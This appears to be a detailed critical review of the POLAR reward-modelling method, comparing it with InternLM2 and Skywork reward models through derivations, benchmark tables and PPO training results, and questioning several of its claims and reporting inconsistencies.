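On short Python programs, the 7B model chose the right answer only 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the 20B model scored 58 per cent. The 7B model's low score may be partly due to a preference for longer answers. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that judged answers by verbosity alone, and it was right only 31 per cent of the time on the same programs, so the longer answer was usually wrong.

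Dou and colleagues tested the 20B model on an altered version of the RMB benchmark. They took questions with several ranked answers, set the best one aside for POLAR to use as a reference, and asked whether each reward model preferred the second-best answer to the third. The 20B model was right 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 for Skywork's 27B model. The 20B model reached about 75 per cent on brainstorming and role playing, but was close to chance on science and engineering (52.4) and creative writing (51.3). Those last two percentages suggest samples of only 84 and 76 pairs, which would give each a standard error of more than five points. Putting the best answer in the prompt lowered the 20B model's average to 64.5.

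### What happened to policies trained against them

Dou and colleagues also used the 7B and 20B reward models to train four chat models with PPO. The policies all came out after the reward models, so the experiment shows how the reward models cope with policies they had not seen. It measured each policy on 20 benchmarks, before and after training:

| Policy | Reward model | General tasks | Instructions | Coding | Reasoning | Mathematics | Knowledge | Average |
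|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 15.59 | 63.35 | 70.69 | 52.95 | 67.60 | 49.39 | 47.36 |
| | 7B | 25.37 | 60.80 | 59.24 | 54.15 | 65.21 | 46.35 | 48.06 |
| | 20B | 26.52 | 62.85 | 58.57 | 52.41 | 64.45 | 45.09 | 47.70 |
| InternLM3-8B | none | 24.07 | 62.65 | 74.40 | 64.37 | 83.11 | 60.94 | 56.49 |
| | 7B | 28.02 | 64.45 | 78.63 | 64.84 | 79.96 | 60.43 | 57.82 |
| | 20B | 28.76 | 66.75 | 74.16 | 64.97 | 82.20 | 60.65 | 58.09 |
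| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 26.52 | 66.05 | 79.24 | 53.83 | 83.47 | 61.98 | 54.95 |
| | 7B | 31.99 | 64.05 | 72.80 | 56.48 | 80.35 | 55.24 | 54.95 |
| | 20B | 33.05 | 68.40 | 74.06 | 55.41 | 82.62 | 58.36 | 56.15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 31.07 | 75.50 | 86.56 | 69.74 | 89.35 | 71.07 | 64.49 |
| | 7B | 36.10 | 75.70 | 83.13 | 69.72 | 87.20 | 64.99 | 64.29 |
| | 20B | 37.98 | 74.45 | 85.76 | 69.32 | 89.35 | 66.68 | 65.25 |

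General tasks improved in all eight runs. Knowledge declined in all eight, coding in seven, and mathematics in seven, with no change in the other.

With the 20B reward model, Llama's overall average rose by only 0.34 points, because large gains on general tasks offset an average loss of 3.2 points on the other 15 benchmarks. The two Qwen models lost an average of 0.6 and 1.3 points on those 15 benchmarks. Only InternLM3 improved on them, by an average of 0.6 points. It was also the only policy from the same laboratory as the reward models, but one policy is too few to show that the reward models work best with InternLM policies.

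The general-task category consists of five tests of open-ended answers, and most of Llama's gain came from two of them. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 23.7 to 51.7 and its WildBench score from −0.9 to 30.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, which uses more difficult requests, fell from 42.3 to 37.3. Both Qwen models also improved greatly on AlpacaEval and got worse on Arena-Hard. Longer answers could explain part of the difference between the two tests, as they might for InternLM2-Chat, but the published results do not include answer lengths.

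When Llama was trained with the 20B reward model, its coding score fell by about 12 points on both HumanEval and MBPP, a drop too large to dismiss as chance. The 7B reward model lowered Llama's coding score almost as much, but raised InternLM3's by more than four points. So although the 20B model did better on the Berkeley programming test, it was not safer to use for training policies to code.

The decline in knowledge came mostly from one multilingual test, MMMLU-Lite, which covers 15 languages. When trained against the 20B reward model, Qwen2.5-32B fell from 60.4 to 47.4 on this test but improved slightly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of exam questions. The InternLM2 models were trained on English and Chinese preferences, so they may score answers in other languages unreliably. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since Qwen2.5-32B also fell to 54.2 when trained against Skywork's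 27B model.

### How fair was the comparison?

Dou and colleagues were proposing a rival method, POLAR, so they had an interest in showing that conventional reward models do badly. They did take some precautions, averaging the results over several random seeds and testing each conventional reward model with and without a reference answer in the prompt. They reported the better result, which was consistently the one without the reference.

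But they did not reproduce COOL RLHF. They do not mention using conditional system prompts, repairing the reward model between rounds, or adding the pretraining loss that InternLM2's developers had used to protect existing skills. Their training set contained 1.25 million prompts, whereas InternLM2's PPO stage used about 200,000 queries, possibly in each of its three rounds. A longer run against a fixed reward model gives the policy more opportunity to exploit that model's errors. The results therefore show what can happen when someone uses a downloaded InternLM2 reward model in ordinary PPO, and they may understate what the full method could achieve.

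The settings alone do not explain the poor results, however. Under the same procedure, Skywork's 27B model produced a higher overall average than InternLM2's 20B for all four policies, and Skywork's 8B model did so for every policy except InternLM3. Training with the 27B model left Llama's coding score at 66.3, a loss of about four points instead of twelve. InternLM2's 20B had beaten both Skywork models at picking right answers in the Berkeley test, but that advantage did not carry over to this training either.

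## How does POLAR learn rewards by telling policies apart?

POLAR scores an answer by estimating how likely it is to have come from the same policy as a reference trajectory, which is an example of the kind of answer wanted. Unlike an ordinary reward model, whose standard of quality is stored in its weights, POLAR takes much of its standard from the reference, so the same answer can score well against one reference and badly against another. The reference serves a similar purpose to the conditional system prompt in InternLM2's reward model, but it is an example of what is wanted rather than a description.

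Developers can train a reward model on this task without annotators. They sample answers from many language models and already know which model wrote each one, so the labels require only computing time.

Dou and colleagues also argue that a developer could never train a reward model on every criterion for ranking answers, because a criterion often has an opposite that reverses the ranking. They want a training task that favours no criterion, much as predicting the next word prepares a language model for many uses without favouring any. The argument shows that no list of criteria can be complete, but it is weaker as an objection to preference labels, because developers only need the criteria that people care about. Someone also still has to choose a criterion later, when picking the references.

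### From the training objective to a ratio of probabilities

The derivation starts from the usual objective of RLHF, in which the policy π maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_init).

Here π_init is the policy before reinforcement learning, and the second term is the KL penalty. The policy that maximises this exactly is

π*(y | x) = π_init(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

It multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so they add to 1.

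Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting policy gives a sound answer 20 per cent of the time and a poor one 80 per cent of the time. The sound answer earns a reward of 1 and the poor one 0. The factor is e², or 7.39, for the sound answer and 1 for the poor one, so the products are 1.48 and 0.80. Dividing each by their sum, 2.28, gives the best policy, which produces sound answers 65 per cent of the time and poor ones 35 per cent of the time.

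Taking logarithms and rearranging turns the formula round:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_init(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

In the example, the first term is 0.59 for the sound answer and −0.41 for the poor one. The difference is 1, as it should be. The second term adds 0.41 to both, and because it is the same for every answer to a prompt, it doesn't affect their ranking.

A reward function and a target policy are therefore two ways of specifying the same thing. If developers knew an answer's probability under both the target policy and the starting policy, they could compute its reward without preference labels. But they rarely have those probabilities, since the target may be a group of human writers or a commercial language model that returns only text. They usually have only a few of the target's answers, often just one per prompt.

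### From a ratio to a distance

To get from probabilities to samples, Dou and colleagues average the reward over the target policy's answers. Leaving out the term with Z, this gives β KL(π* ‖ π_init), which is zero when the two policies are identical. They conclude that a reward model can measure how different two policies are, and define the difference between the policy in training and the target as

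D(π, π*) = average of r(y, y* | x),

where y comes from the policy in training and y* from the target. In their conference slides, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, likewise describe POLAR as measuring the "relative distance" between candidate and reference policies.

This definition has the wrong sign. If D is a distance and equals the average reward, policies far from the target get higher rewards than policies close to it. Yet Dou and colleagues write just afterwards that a smaller difference yields a larger reward, which is what training needs. The error comes from the averaging step, where the KL divergence measures how far the starting policy has to move and so is largest when the two policies differ most. Adding a minus sign would fix the definition, as would calling D a measure of similarity. The pretraining loss has the correct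 sign, so the error affects only the explanation, not the trained model.

A more serious gap lies between the ratio and the learned score. The ratio compares the probability of one answer under two particular policies, whereas POLAR computes its score from two pieces of text, without access to either policy's probabilities. Many different policies could have produced the same reference, so one reference gives little information about what else its policy might have written. The formula also holds for any reward function, including a bad one, so it cannot show that recognising policies is a better way to learn rewards than comparing preferences. It motivates the method, but the case for the method has to rest on what the loss trains the model to do and how well the resulting model works.

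### What the pretraining loss teaches

Each training example contains a prompt p and three trajectories. Policy A writes two of them, A1 and A2, and policy B writes the third, B1. A1 serves as the reference, and the loss is

−log σ( r(p, A1, A2) − r(p, A1, B1) ).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with A2 as the preferred answer. It falls when the model scores policy A's second answer higher than policy B's answer.

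To score a candidate answer, the model takes as input the prompt and the reference, a separator, the prompt again with the candidate answer, and a closing marker. Dou and colleagues take the score from the output at the closing marker, as in InternLM2's reward model, but the input is about twice as long.

If a reference always gave away its author, the score that minimises the loss would be

log( π_A(y | p) / π_others(y | p) ) + a constant,

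where π_others is the average of the other policies in the pool. This resembles the ratio in the derivation, with policy A as the target. But the denominator is the rest of the pool, whereas the derivation needs the policy that PPO starts from. Features that most of the pool shares therefore count for little, and features that set policy A apart count for a lot. The constant depends on the prompt and the reference, because the loss never compares scores across different references. A score of −6 has no meaning on its own.

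In practice, a reference only hints at who wrote it. Consider a pool of two policies. Policy A answers correctly 90 per cent of the time and policy B 30 per cent. Policy A also opens 95 per cent of its answers with "Certainly!", which policy B does only 5 per cent of the time. If the model could see only one of these features at a time, it would learn the following gaps:

| The reference | Candidate that scores higher | How often it shares the reference's author | Gap in score |
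|---|---|---|---|
| is correct | the correct one | 73% | 0.98 |
| is wrong | the wrong one | 84% | 1.67 |
| opens with "Certainly!" | the one that does too | 95% | 2.89 |

Correctness affects the reward because the policies differ in how often they are correct. If they were equally accurate, correctness would not help identify which policy wrote an answer, so it would add nothing to the reward. When the reference is wrong, the wrong candidate scores higher. The opening word counts for about three times as much as a correct answer because it is better evidence of which policy wrote the text.

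The method is more likely to work with a large pool of policies. A single mannerism cannot separate more than a hundred of them, so the model also has to use other differences, including factual knowledge, reasoning, tone and formatting. This could teach it in detail how answers vary. Pretraining does not separate useful differences from useless ones, but a later stage of training could direct the model towards those that people care about.

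### The policy pool and the data

Most of the pretraining data consists of ordinary text that different language models have continued. Dou and colleagues take a passage from the kind of corpus used to train language models and keep its first 1 to 1,024 tokens. They pick two policies at random. One continues the text twice and the other once, with each continuation limited to 4,096 tokens.

| Source | Policies | Tokens |
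|---|---|---|
| Base models, which have had no instruction training | 131 | 3.56 trillion |
| Chat models answering instructions | 53 | 0.04 trillion |

Chat models wrote only about 1 per cent of the 3.60 trillion tokens, although POLAR is meant to score chat answers. Dou and colleagues included a small share of instructions for variety. Even if every text had the maximum length, the data would contain well over 100 million examples, compared with the 2.4 million preference pairs used to train InternLM2's reward model.

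The pool is also less varied than its size suggests, because 78 of the 131 base policies are checkpoints from the training of a single model, InternLM3-8B. The other 53 come from a few families, mainly Llama, Qwen, Yi, ChatGLM, DeepSeek, Gemma and InternLM. If every base policy was equally likely to be picked, about 35 per cent of the examples would compare two InternLM3-8B checkpoints. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one would be instructive, since they differ mainly in how much the model has learned, but neighbouring checkpoints may be nearly impossible to tell apart.

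Three of the four chat models that Dou and colleagues later trained with POLAR were already in the pool: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The fourth, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, is the chat version of the model that supplied the checkpoints. POLAR's training data therefore included text from all four models or their close relatives, unlike the training data of the InternLM2 reward models in the same experiment.

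Some policies got stuck repeating themselves during sampling. Dou and colleagues shortened the repeated passages but didn't remove them entirely, because a tendency to loop is characteristic of the policy. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how much a policy's answers vary, to 1.0. A low temperature gave POLAR too little contrast to learn from, and a high one distorted each policy's character. They also let each policy choose only among its 50 most likely tokens at each step, and used the same top-p threshold, 0.9, as InternLM2's PPO runs.

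### What pretraining cost

Dou and colleagues built POLAR from pretrained InternLM2.5 language models, which they trained for one pass through the new data. They chose the learning rate and batch size by extrapolating from trials on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

| | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.94 trillion tokens | 3.6 trillion tokens |
| Nvidia H800 processors | 320 | 912 |
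| Duration | 57 hours | 175 hours |
| Processor-hours | about 18,000 | about 160,000 |

The processor-hours cover only the training of the reward model, not the computation the policies used to generate its training data. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that generating this data takes far more computation than preparing ordinary training text, but they do not give a figure. The base policies average about 12 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six. As a rough estimate, if each base policy generated an equal share of the data, generating it would have taken more than half as much computation as training the 7B model on it.

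Most groups outside large laboratories could not afford this pretraining, but they can skip it because the pretrained models are available alongside the finished ones. InternLM's *POLAR*, the project's code repository, recommends the pretrained versions to anyone who wants to fine-tune a reward model to their own preferences. The code and weights are both available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

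### Fine-tuning on human rankings

After pretraining, POLAR can judge whether two texts seem to share an author, but it has no information about which differences matter to people. Dou and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that staff annotators had ranked. The loss is

−log σ( r(p, best, middle) − r(p, best, worst) ).

The best answer serves as the reference, and the model learns to score the middle answer higher than the worst. This uses the ranking as a proxy for policy similarity, as if the middle answer came from a policy closer to the one that wrote the best answer.

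This stage can correct some habits the model learned in pretraining. Suppose the worst of three answers copies the style of the best one but gets a fact wrong, while the middle answer is correct but reads quite differently. A pretrained model would probably score the worst answer above the middle one. With training on the human ranking, it learns to favour the correct answer.

But the loss does not require the model to use the best answer as a reference. A model could satisfy it by rating only the quality of the other two, because the label records an ordinary preference, that annotators liked the middle answer more than the worst. Any tendency to compare answers with the reference must come from pretraining or from the reference being useful for judging the other two.

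The appendix describes the training pairs differently. There, the best and middle answers form a positive pair, and the middle and worst answers form a negative pair. Taken literally, this would give the loss

−log σ( r(p, best, middle) − r(p, middle, worst) ),

in which the reference changes between the two scores. A model could minimise this loss by rating the references and ignoring the candidates, since the best answer is always better than the middle one. Such a model would be useless in PPO, where every answer to a prompt faces the same reference. The appendix is probably just loosely worded. The format that InternLM gives for fine-tuning data has one reference, one chosen answer and one rejected answer, which fits the loss in the main text.

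The two accounts also differ on where the answers came from. In the main text, one policy generates all three. According to the appendix, most prompts came from public preference collections, mainly UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which already had two answers for each prompt. Dou and colleagues added a third from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. A smaller set of prompts came from users of online chat services, with three answers from various models. If the added answer usually ranked first, the typical example had a strong model's answer as the reference and two weaker ones as candidates. This resembles the situation in PPO but differs from judging three answers from one policy.

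Fine-tuning used 150,000 labelled prompts, a sixteenth of the number of preference pairs used for InternLM2. For the 7B model, it took 16 processors about half an hour, or 8 processor-hours. Dou and colleagues also claim that POLAR needs far less labelled data than other reward models, and they list Skywork-Reward-8B as using about 40 million labelled examples. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they give its training data as 80,000 preference pairs, the figure that Liu and colleagues reported. By that count, POLAR needed more labelled prompts than Skywork's model did. The claim is better supported by the comparison with WorldPM-72B, a reward model from Alibaba's Qwen group that learned from about 15 million pairs, though most of those came from public forums rather than paid annotators.

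### Scoring against a reference

During PPO, every prompt comes with a reference trajectory, and POLAR rewards the policy by scoring its answer against that reference. The policy never sees the reference. Dou and colleagues call this procedure reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). They took each reference from a model picked at random from the four strong models that had supplied answers for fine-tuning, so this stage needed no annotators. But it did need 1.25 million reference answers. Those carry much of the information about what a good answer looks like, so POLAR saves preference labels partly by using another kind of supervision instead.

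The developers illustrate the scoring with a well-known test question, which asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". In the paper, the reference is one short sentence with the correct answer, 3. InternLM's repository repeats the test with a longer reference that spells out the word before giving the total. The wording of the candidates differs slightly between the two versions, but POLAR-7B's scores are easy to compare:

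| Answer | Short reference | Long reference |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 0.690 | 0.055 |
| Short and correct | −1.341 | −6.707 |
| Correct steps, correct total | −6.476 | −2.006 |
| Wrong steps, correct total | −9.289 | −7.105 |
| Correct steps, wrong total | −9.562 | −7.133 |
| Wrong steps, wrong total | −10.937 | −8.469 |
| Short and wrong | −9.523 | −10.820 |

With the short reference, every fully correct answer scores higher than every flawed one. The model is clearly doing more than matching words. Changing only the 3 in the reference to a 2 lowers the score by 10.2 points. An answer that spells out the word shares little text with the reference, yet it scores 3.0 points higher than the answer with the 2.

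The score also depends heavily on how closely an answer's form matches the reference. When the reference is short, a short correct answer scores 5.1 points higher than one that also gives correct steps. When the reference is long, the answer with steps scores 4.7 points higher. Neither result reflects a general preference for or against showing steps.

In the long version, form nearly outweighs correctness. The short correct answer scores only 0.43 points more than one that counts correctly but then gives the wrong total. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means a 0.61 probability in favour of the correct answer. On a different question, the wrong answer could plausibly score higher.

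A creative task in the paper, summing up the first *Dune* novel in one short, witty sentence, shows a similar pattern. The reference scored 0.467. A good summary unlike the reference scored −6.918, and a copy of the reference with magic and dark wizards in place of spice and sandworms scored −7.711. POLAR ranked the good summary above the inaccurate copy, but the gap between them was much smaller than the gap between the reference and either one.

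These examples are few and chosen by the developers, so they illustrate the scoring but do not show how often it works. They also point to a limit of the approach, since in each one any good answer that differs from the reference scores several points below an exact copy. An answer better than the reference would probably also score lower than a copy. Policies are therefore rewarded for resembling whoever wrote the references, which makes the quality of the references important. Dou and colleagues suggest supplying several references per prompt for open-ended tasks, which would at least reduce the dependence on one writer's choices. They also report that, in early trials where the reference answers a different prompt that calls for similar reasoning, POLAR can still give correct answers higher rewards.

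### How POLAR differs from adversarial imitation

Researchers had used discriminators as a source of reward long before POLAR. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) introduced a method, GAIL for short, in which a learner imitates an expert by trying to fool a classifier. The classifier, or discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the learner and not from the expert. It trains to increase

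average of log D over the learner's actions + average of log(1 − D) over the expert's actions,

while the learner trains to make log D small, which means acting in ways that the discriminator attributes to the expert. The two take turns. In theory, the process minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the behaviour of the learner and that of the expert, a measure of difference that reaches zero only when they match.

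Suppose an expert shows the working in 80 per cent of answers and the learner in 20 per cent. The best discriminator sets D to 0.2 for answers with working and 0.8 for answers without, so the learner starts to show its working more often. The discriminator then retrains on the learner's new answers. Once the learner also shows its working 80 per cent of the time, D is 0.5 for both kinds of answer, and training no longer favours either.

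GAIL's discriminator therefore changes with the learner. So does the discriminator in a later variant, which rewards the policy with the discriminator's log-odds and always takes the discriminator's negative examples from the current policy (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). The scores describe how the learner differs from the expert at that moment, and they need not be a lasting measure of quality. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) likewise notes that GAIL's learned rewards may not correspond to any true reward, even though they can make the learner match the expert.

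POLAR trains its discriminator once on many policies, rather than tying it to a particular learner or expert, and a reference then specifies the target policy. Dou and colleagues present this as the main advance over GAIL and a related method called DIRECT, which trains its discriminator on the learner's own past successes. Those methods handle one task at a time, whereas POLAR can score a new task as soon as someone supplies references. Dou and colleagues correctly add that POLAR's pretraining needs no expert demonstrations, but the references used in PPO are effectively demonstrations.

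The drawback is that POLAR stays fixed while the policy changes, so its rewards keep pushing the policy even after it matches its target. Suppose that 60 per cent of the references show their working, and that an answer scores about 5 points more when its form matches the reference, as in the strawberry example. The policy has no information about which kind of reference its answer will be compared with. Showing the working scores 5 points more in 60 per cent of cases and 5 points less in the other 40 per cent, so its average advantage is 1 point. PPO will therefore push the policy towards showing its working almost every time. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, as in InternLM2's training, going from showing it half the time to always would add only about 0.007 to the penalty.

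This overshooting may be harmless or even welcome, for instance when the feature is correctness. It is a problem when POLAR overrates the feature, and a frozen discriminator cannot detect this. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a method that learns a discriminator from human demonstrations, in which the policy learned to exploit length. Refitting the discriminator during training suppressed the exploit, although the discriminator still used length as a feature.

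A developer could treat POLAR in the same way, or patch it between rounds of PPO as Cai and colleagues patched InternLM2's reward model. A full round of fine-tuning takes 8 processor-hours, so new labels would probably cost more than the computation. Dou and colleagues describe no such repairs in their own PPO runs, which used one fixed version of POLAR throughout.

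## How strong is the evidence for POLAR?

In all four comparisons that Dou and colleagues ran, policies trained against POLAR improved more than policies trained against ordinary reward models. They also avoided the losses in coding and knowledge that followed training with the InternLM2 reward models. It is less clear how much of this is due to pretraining, the new part of the method. Only one PPO experiment, on a single policy, isolates the effect of pretraining, and in the preference tests the 7B model did as well without it.

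### Ranking the second-best answer above the third

The preference tests use 3,162 questions from the RMB benchmark. For each question, POLAR is given the top-ranked answer as a reference and has to score the second-ranked answer above the third. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The two rivals were tested without the reference.

| Reward model | Overall | STEM | Creative writing | Harmlessness |
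|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 66.7 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 66.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 72.4 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| Embedding similarity to the reference | 65.5 | 72.9 | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| POLAR-1.8B, pretraining only | 66.3 | 66.7 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| Ordinary 7B model, POLAR's labels | 70.8 | 54.8 | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| 7B model with references, no pretraining | 76.5 | 77.4 | 86.8 | 78.4 |
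| POLAR-1.8B | 74.0 | 79.8 | 85.5 | 74.2 |
| POLAR-7B | 76.3 | 81.0 | 85.5 | 77.7 |

The paper's abstract highlights two of the twelve categories. On STEM questions, accuracy rises from 54.8 per cent for the best rival to 81.0 for POLAR-7B, and on creative writing from 57.9 to 85.5. Dou and colleagues do not report the number of questions in each category, but the percentages fit 84 STEM questions, with 46 and 68 right, and 76 creative ones, with 44 and 65 right. If these counts are correct, the 95 per cent intervals are about 13 to 40 points for the STEM gain and 14 to 41 for the creative writing gain. The gains are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain.

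They are also the most favourable of the twelve. In role playing, POLAR-7B scored 67.7 per cent and InternLM2's 20B model scored 75.0 per cent. POLAR-7B also trailed in brainstorming and instruction following.

The rivals' figures in the abstract are also slightly too low. Dou and colleagues write that they report each rival's better result from two settings, with and without the reference in the prompt. But with the reference, the InternLM2 20B model reached 60.7 per cent on STEM, and both that model and Skywork's 27B model reached 60.5 per cent on creative writing. Perhaps they chose the setting by overall accuracy rather than separately for each category. Compared with these higher figures, POLAR-7B's gains shrink to 20 points on STEM and 25 on creative writing.

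The reference accounts for most of the remaining gap. When Dou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on the same labels and references but without the pretraining, it scored 77.4 per cent on STEM and 86.8 on creative writing. An ordinary 7B model trained on the same labels without references scored 54.8 and 65.8. Seeing the best answer to a science question makes the model's task easier, because it often settles which of two other answers is right.

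Even a crude comparison with the reference usually picks the right answer in these two categories. Dou and colleagues also scored answers with OpenAI's Text-Embedding-3-Large, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. Choosing the answer more similar to the reference was right 72.9 per cent of the time on STEM and 78.1 per cent on creative writing. POLAR-7B scored seven or eight points higher, but that lead could be due to chance in samples of this size. The percentages for the embedding method also do not fit the same numbers of questions as the other results, so Dou and colleagues may have computed them on a different subset.

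Over the whole test, however, embeddings were right only 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for POLAR-1.8B. They scored only 47.1 per cent on coding, where a small change in the text can determine whether a program works. These results support the claim that POLAR measures more than the similarity of two texts. But pretraining alone did not produce this ability, because POLAR-1.8B scored 66.3 per cent before fine-tuning, about the same as the embeddings.

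The 1.8-billion-parameter model had an overall accuracy of 74.0 per cent with pretraining and 72.6 per cent without it. At 7 billion parameters, the model without pretraining was 0.2 points ahead. With a few thousand questions, the standard error of such a difference is about one point, so neither result shows that pretraining affects preference accuracy. References raised accuracy much more, by 9.3 points at the smaller size and 5.7 at the larger.

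The overall averages understate POLAR's advantage over its rivals on questions that don't test harmlessness. A plain average of Skywork's twelve category scores would be 66.5, but the published figure is 72.4, so it must give larger categories more weight. The percentages suggest that harmlessness questions make up somewhat more than half of the test, and on those Skywork's 27B model came within two points of POLAR-7B. On the rest, POLAR-7B was right about 75 per cent of the time and Skywork's model about 68 per cent.

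Dou and colleagues also built a second test from real users' queries, with rankings by human annotators, but they don't report its results separately. Those results would have been a useful check on the benchmark.

### Policies trained against POLAR

The PPO tests are more important because the reward model is meant for training policies. They cover the same four chat models and 20 benchmarks as the runs with the InternLM2 reward models. WorldPM-72B, with ten times as many parameters as POLAR-7B, was the strongest of the five rivals.

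| Policy | Before PPO | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

POLAR-7B raised the averages by 6.0 to 9.0 points and beat WorldPM-72B by 2.1 to 6.7 points. Even POLAR-1.8B beat WorldPM with every policy.

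With POLAR-7B, all four policies improved in all six categories: general tasks, instruction following, coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Only five of the 80 individual results were lower than before training, and only one fell by more than two points: Llama's score on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, dropped from 60.7 to 50.7. Training with every other reward model also lowered that score, so the cause is probably the training setup or Llama itself.

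AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, on which a language model grades open-ended answers, account for 59 per cent of Llama's gain in average score, 62 per cent of Qwen2.5-32B's, and slightly under half of the gain for each of the other two policies. Llama's AlpacaEval score rose from 23.7 to 72.3. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 wrote some of the references, so a policy that learns to resemble those references may score higher with a judge model from the same company for reasons unrelated to quality. Longer answers could also have raised the scores, but Dou and colleagues do not report answer lengths.

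The results are less dramatic without the general-task category, but they still favour POLAR. On the other 15 benchmarks, the four policies trained with POLAR-7B gained between 3.0 and 4.8 points on average. When trained with InternLM2's 20B reward model, three of the four had lower average scores on those benchmarks than before training.

Some of those gains may come from changes in the format of the answers. Llama scored only 46.9 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the right ending for a passage, while InternLM3 scored 88.9. After training with POLAR-7B, Llama scored 67.8. PPO on chat prompts seems unlikely to have taught it that much common sense. More plausibly, Llama had often answered in a format that the scoring program could not parse, and training made its answers more consistent, which would still be an improvement, though a less interesting one.

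None of the 20 benchmarks tests safety. POLAR's fine-tuning data and the PPO prompts both drew on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collection, and harmlessness counts heavily in the preference test. Yet the published results do not show whether the trained policies refuse dangerous requests more or less often than before.

### Labels, references and pretraining

To find out where the gains came from, Dou and colleagues trained two simpler kinds of reward model on POLAR's labels. One was an ordinary reward model that scored each answer by itself. The other compared answers with a reference, like POLAR, but started from an InternLM2.5 language model without the extra pretraining. They then used each to train InternLM3-8B:

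| Reward model used in PPO | 1.8B | Added | 7B | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.49 | | 56.49 | |
| Ordinary, with POLAR's labels | 57.60 | 1.11 | 59.73 | 3.24 |
| With references | 59.45 | 1.85 | 60.76 | 1.03 |
| With references and pretraining | 62.60 | 3.15 | 63.18 | 2.42 |

Pretraining accounts for about half of the total gain at 1.8 billion parameters and just over a third at 7 billion. The test set sizes imply a standard error of roughly half a point for the difference between two of these averages, not counting variation between training runs. The effect of pretraining is much larger than that, but the one-point effect of references at 7 billion could be due to chance.

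The ordinary 7B model's 59.73 beats the 58.09 from InternLM2's 20B model and the 58.34 from Skywork's 27B, although the 7B model had neither references nor pretraining. A good part of POLAR's lead over those two models therefore comes from its labelled data. The labels may be better, or they may suit this experiment better, because the fine-tuning prompts and the PPO prompts came from the same public collections. Dou and colleagues made sure that no prompt appeared in both sets, but the two sets still contain the same kinds of request.

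The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the ordinary model. Dou and colleagues say they trained it on the same preference pairs as POLAR, without the references. If so, its training data included only the middle and worst of the three ranked answers to each prompt. An ordinary reward model could have used all three pairs that such a ranking yields. They also trained the ordinary model with POLAR's settings, which they had selected by trying several configurations of POLAR.

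At 7 billion parameters, pretraining helped mainly with open-ended answers and instructions. It added 6.2 points on general tasks and 5.0 on instruction following, but only 1.4 in mathematics and less than one point each in coding, reasoning and knowledge. So pretraining is probably not the main reason POLAR avoids the damage that the InternLM2 reward models did to coding. Like POLAR, the 7B model with references but no pretraining raised InternLM3's average in every category.

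Pretraining can improve PPO without improving preference accuracy. Dou and colleagues conclude that preference tests poorly predict how useful a reward model is in training. One possible reason is that PPO moves the policy towards unusual answers that score highly, whereas a preference test uses a fixed set of ordinary ones. A reward model pretrained on text from well over a hundred policies may make fewer errors on the unusual answers. If so, pretraining makes POLAR harder to exploit, as its developers hoped.

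A more mundane explanation is that pretraining spreads the scores more widely, which weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward and lets the policy move further from its starting point. POLAR-7B's scores in the strawberry example spanned more than 11 points. Dou and colleagues do not report the spread of the scores, whether they rescaled them, or how far each policy moved. Plotting benchmark scores against KL divergence for each reward model, as Gao and colleagues did in their overoptimisation experiments, would distinguish between the two explanations.

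The choice of policy is a more serious weakness. Dou and colleagues ran this ablation only on InternLM3-8B. Checkpoints of its base version made up more than half of the base policies in POLAR's pretraining pool, so POLAR was pretrained on far more text from this model than from any other. Pretraining may therefore have helped more here than it would with an unrelated policy. Repeating the ablation on Llama, where POLAR-7B's total gain was largest, would have been more informative.

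The ablation also doesn't control for computing power, because it compares POLAR with a model that received no extra pretraining. Ordinary next-word training on the same text might have helped too, simply because the model would have been trained on trillions of tokens written by other language models. The ablation therefore supports large-scale pretraining on text from many policies, but it can't establish that recognising policies is the best task to pretrain on.

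### Could the policies have learned from the references directly?

The reward used to train POLAR's policies relied on reference answers from GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models, while the published results for the rivals come from runs without references. POLAR therefore passes on some of the stronger models' abilities, and the gains might come from the references rather than the reward model.

To test whether the references alone could explain the gains from PPO, Dou and colleagues trained three of the policies on the references with SFT. InternLM3-8B's average went from 56.49 to 56.44 after SFT, compared with 63.18 after PPO with POLAR-7B. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.66 after SFT and 60.90 after PPO, and Qwen2.5-32B averaged 65.82 after SFT and 70.47 after PPO. These results are good evidence that access to the references is not enough to explain the gains.

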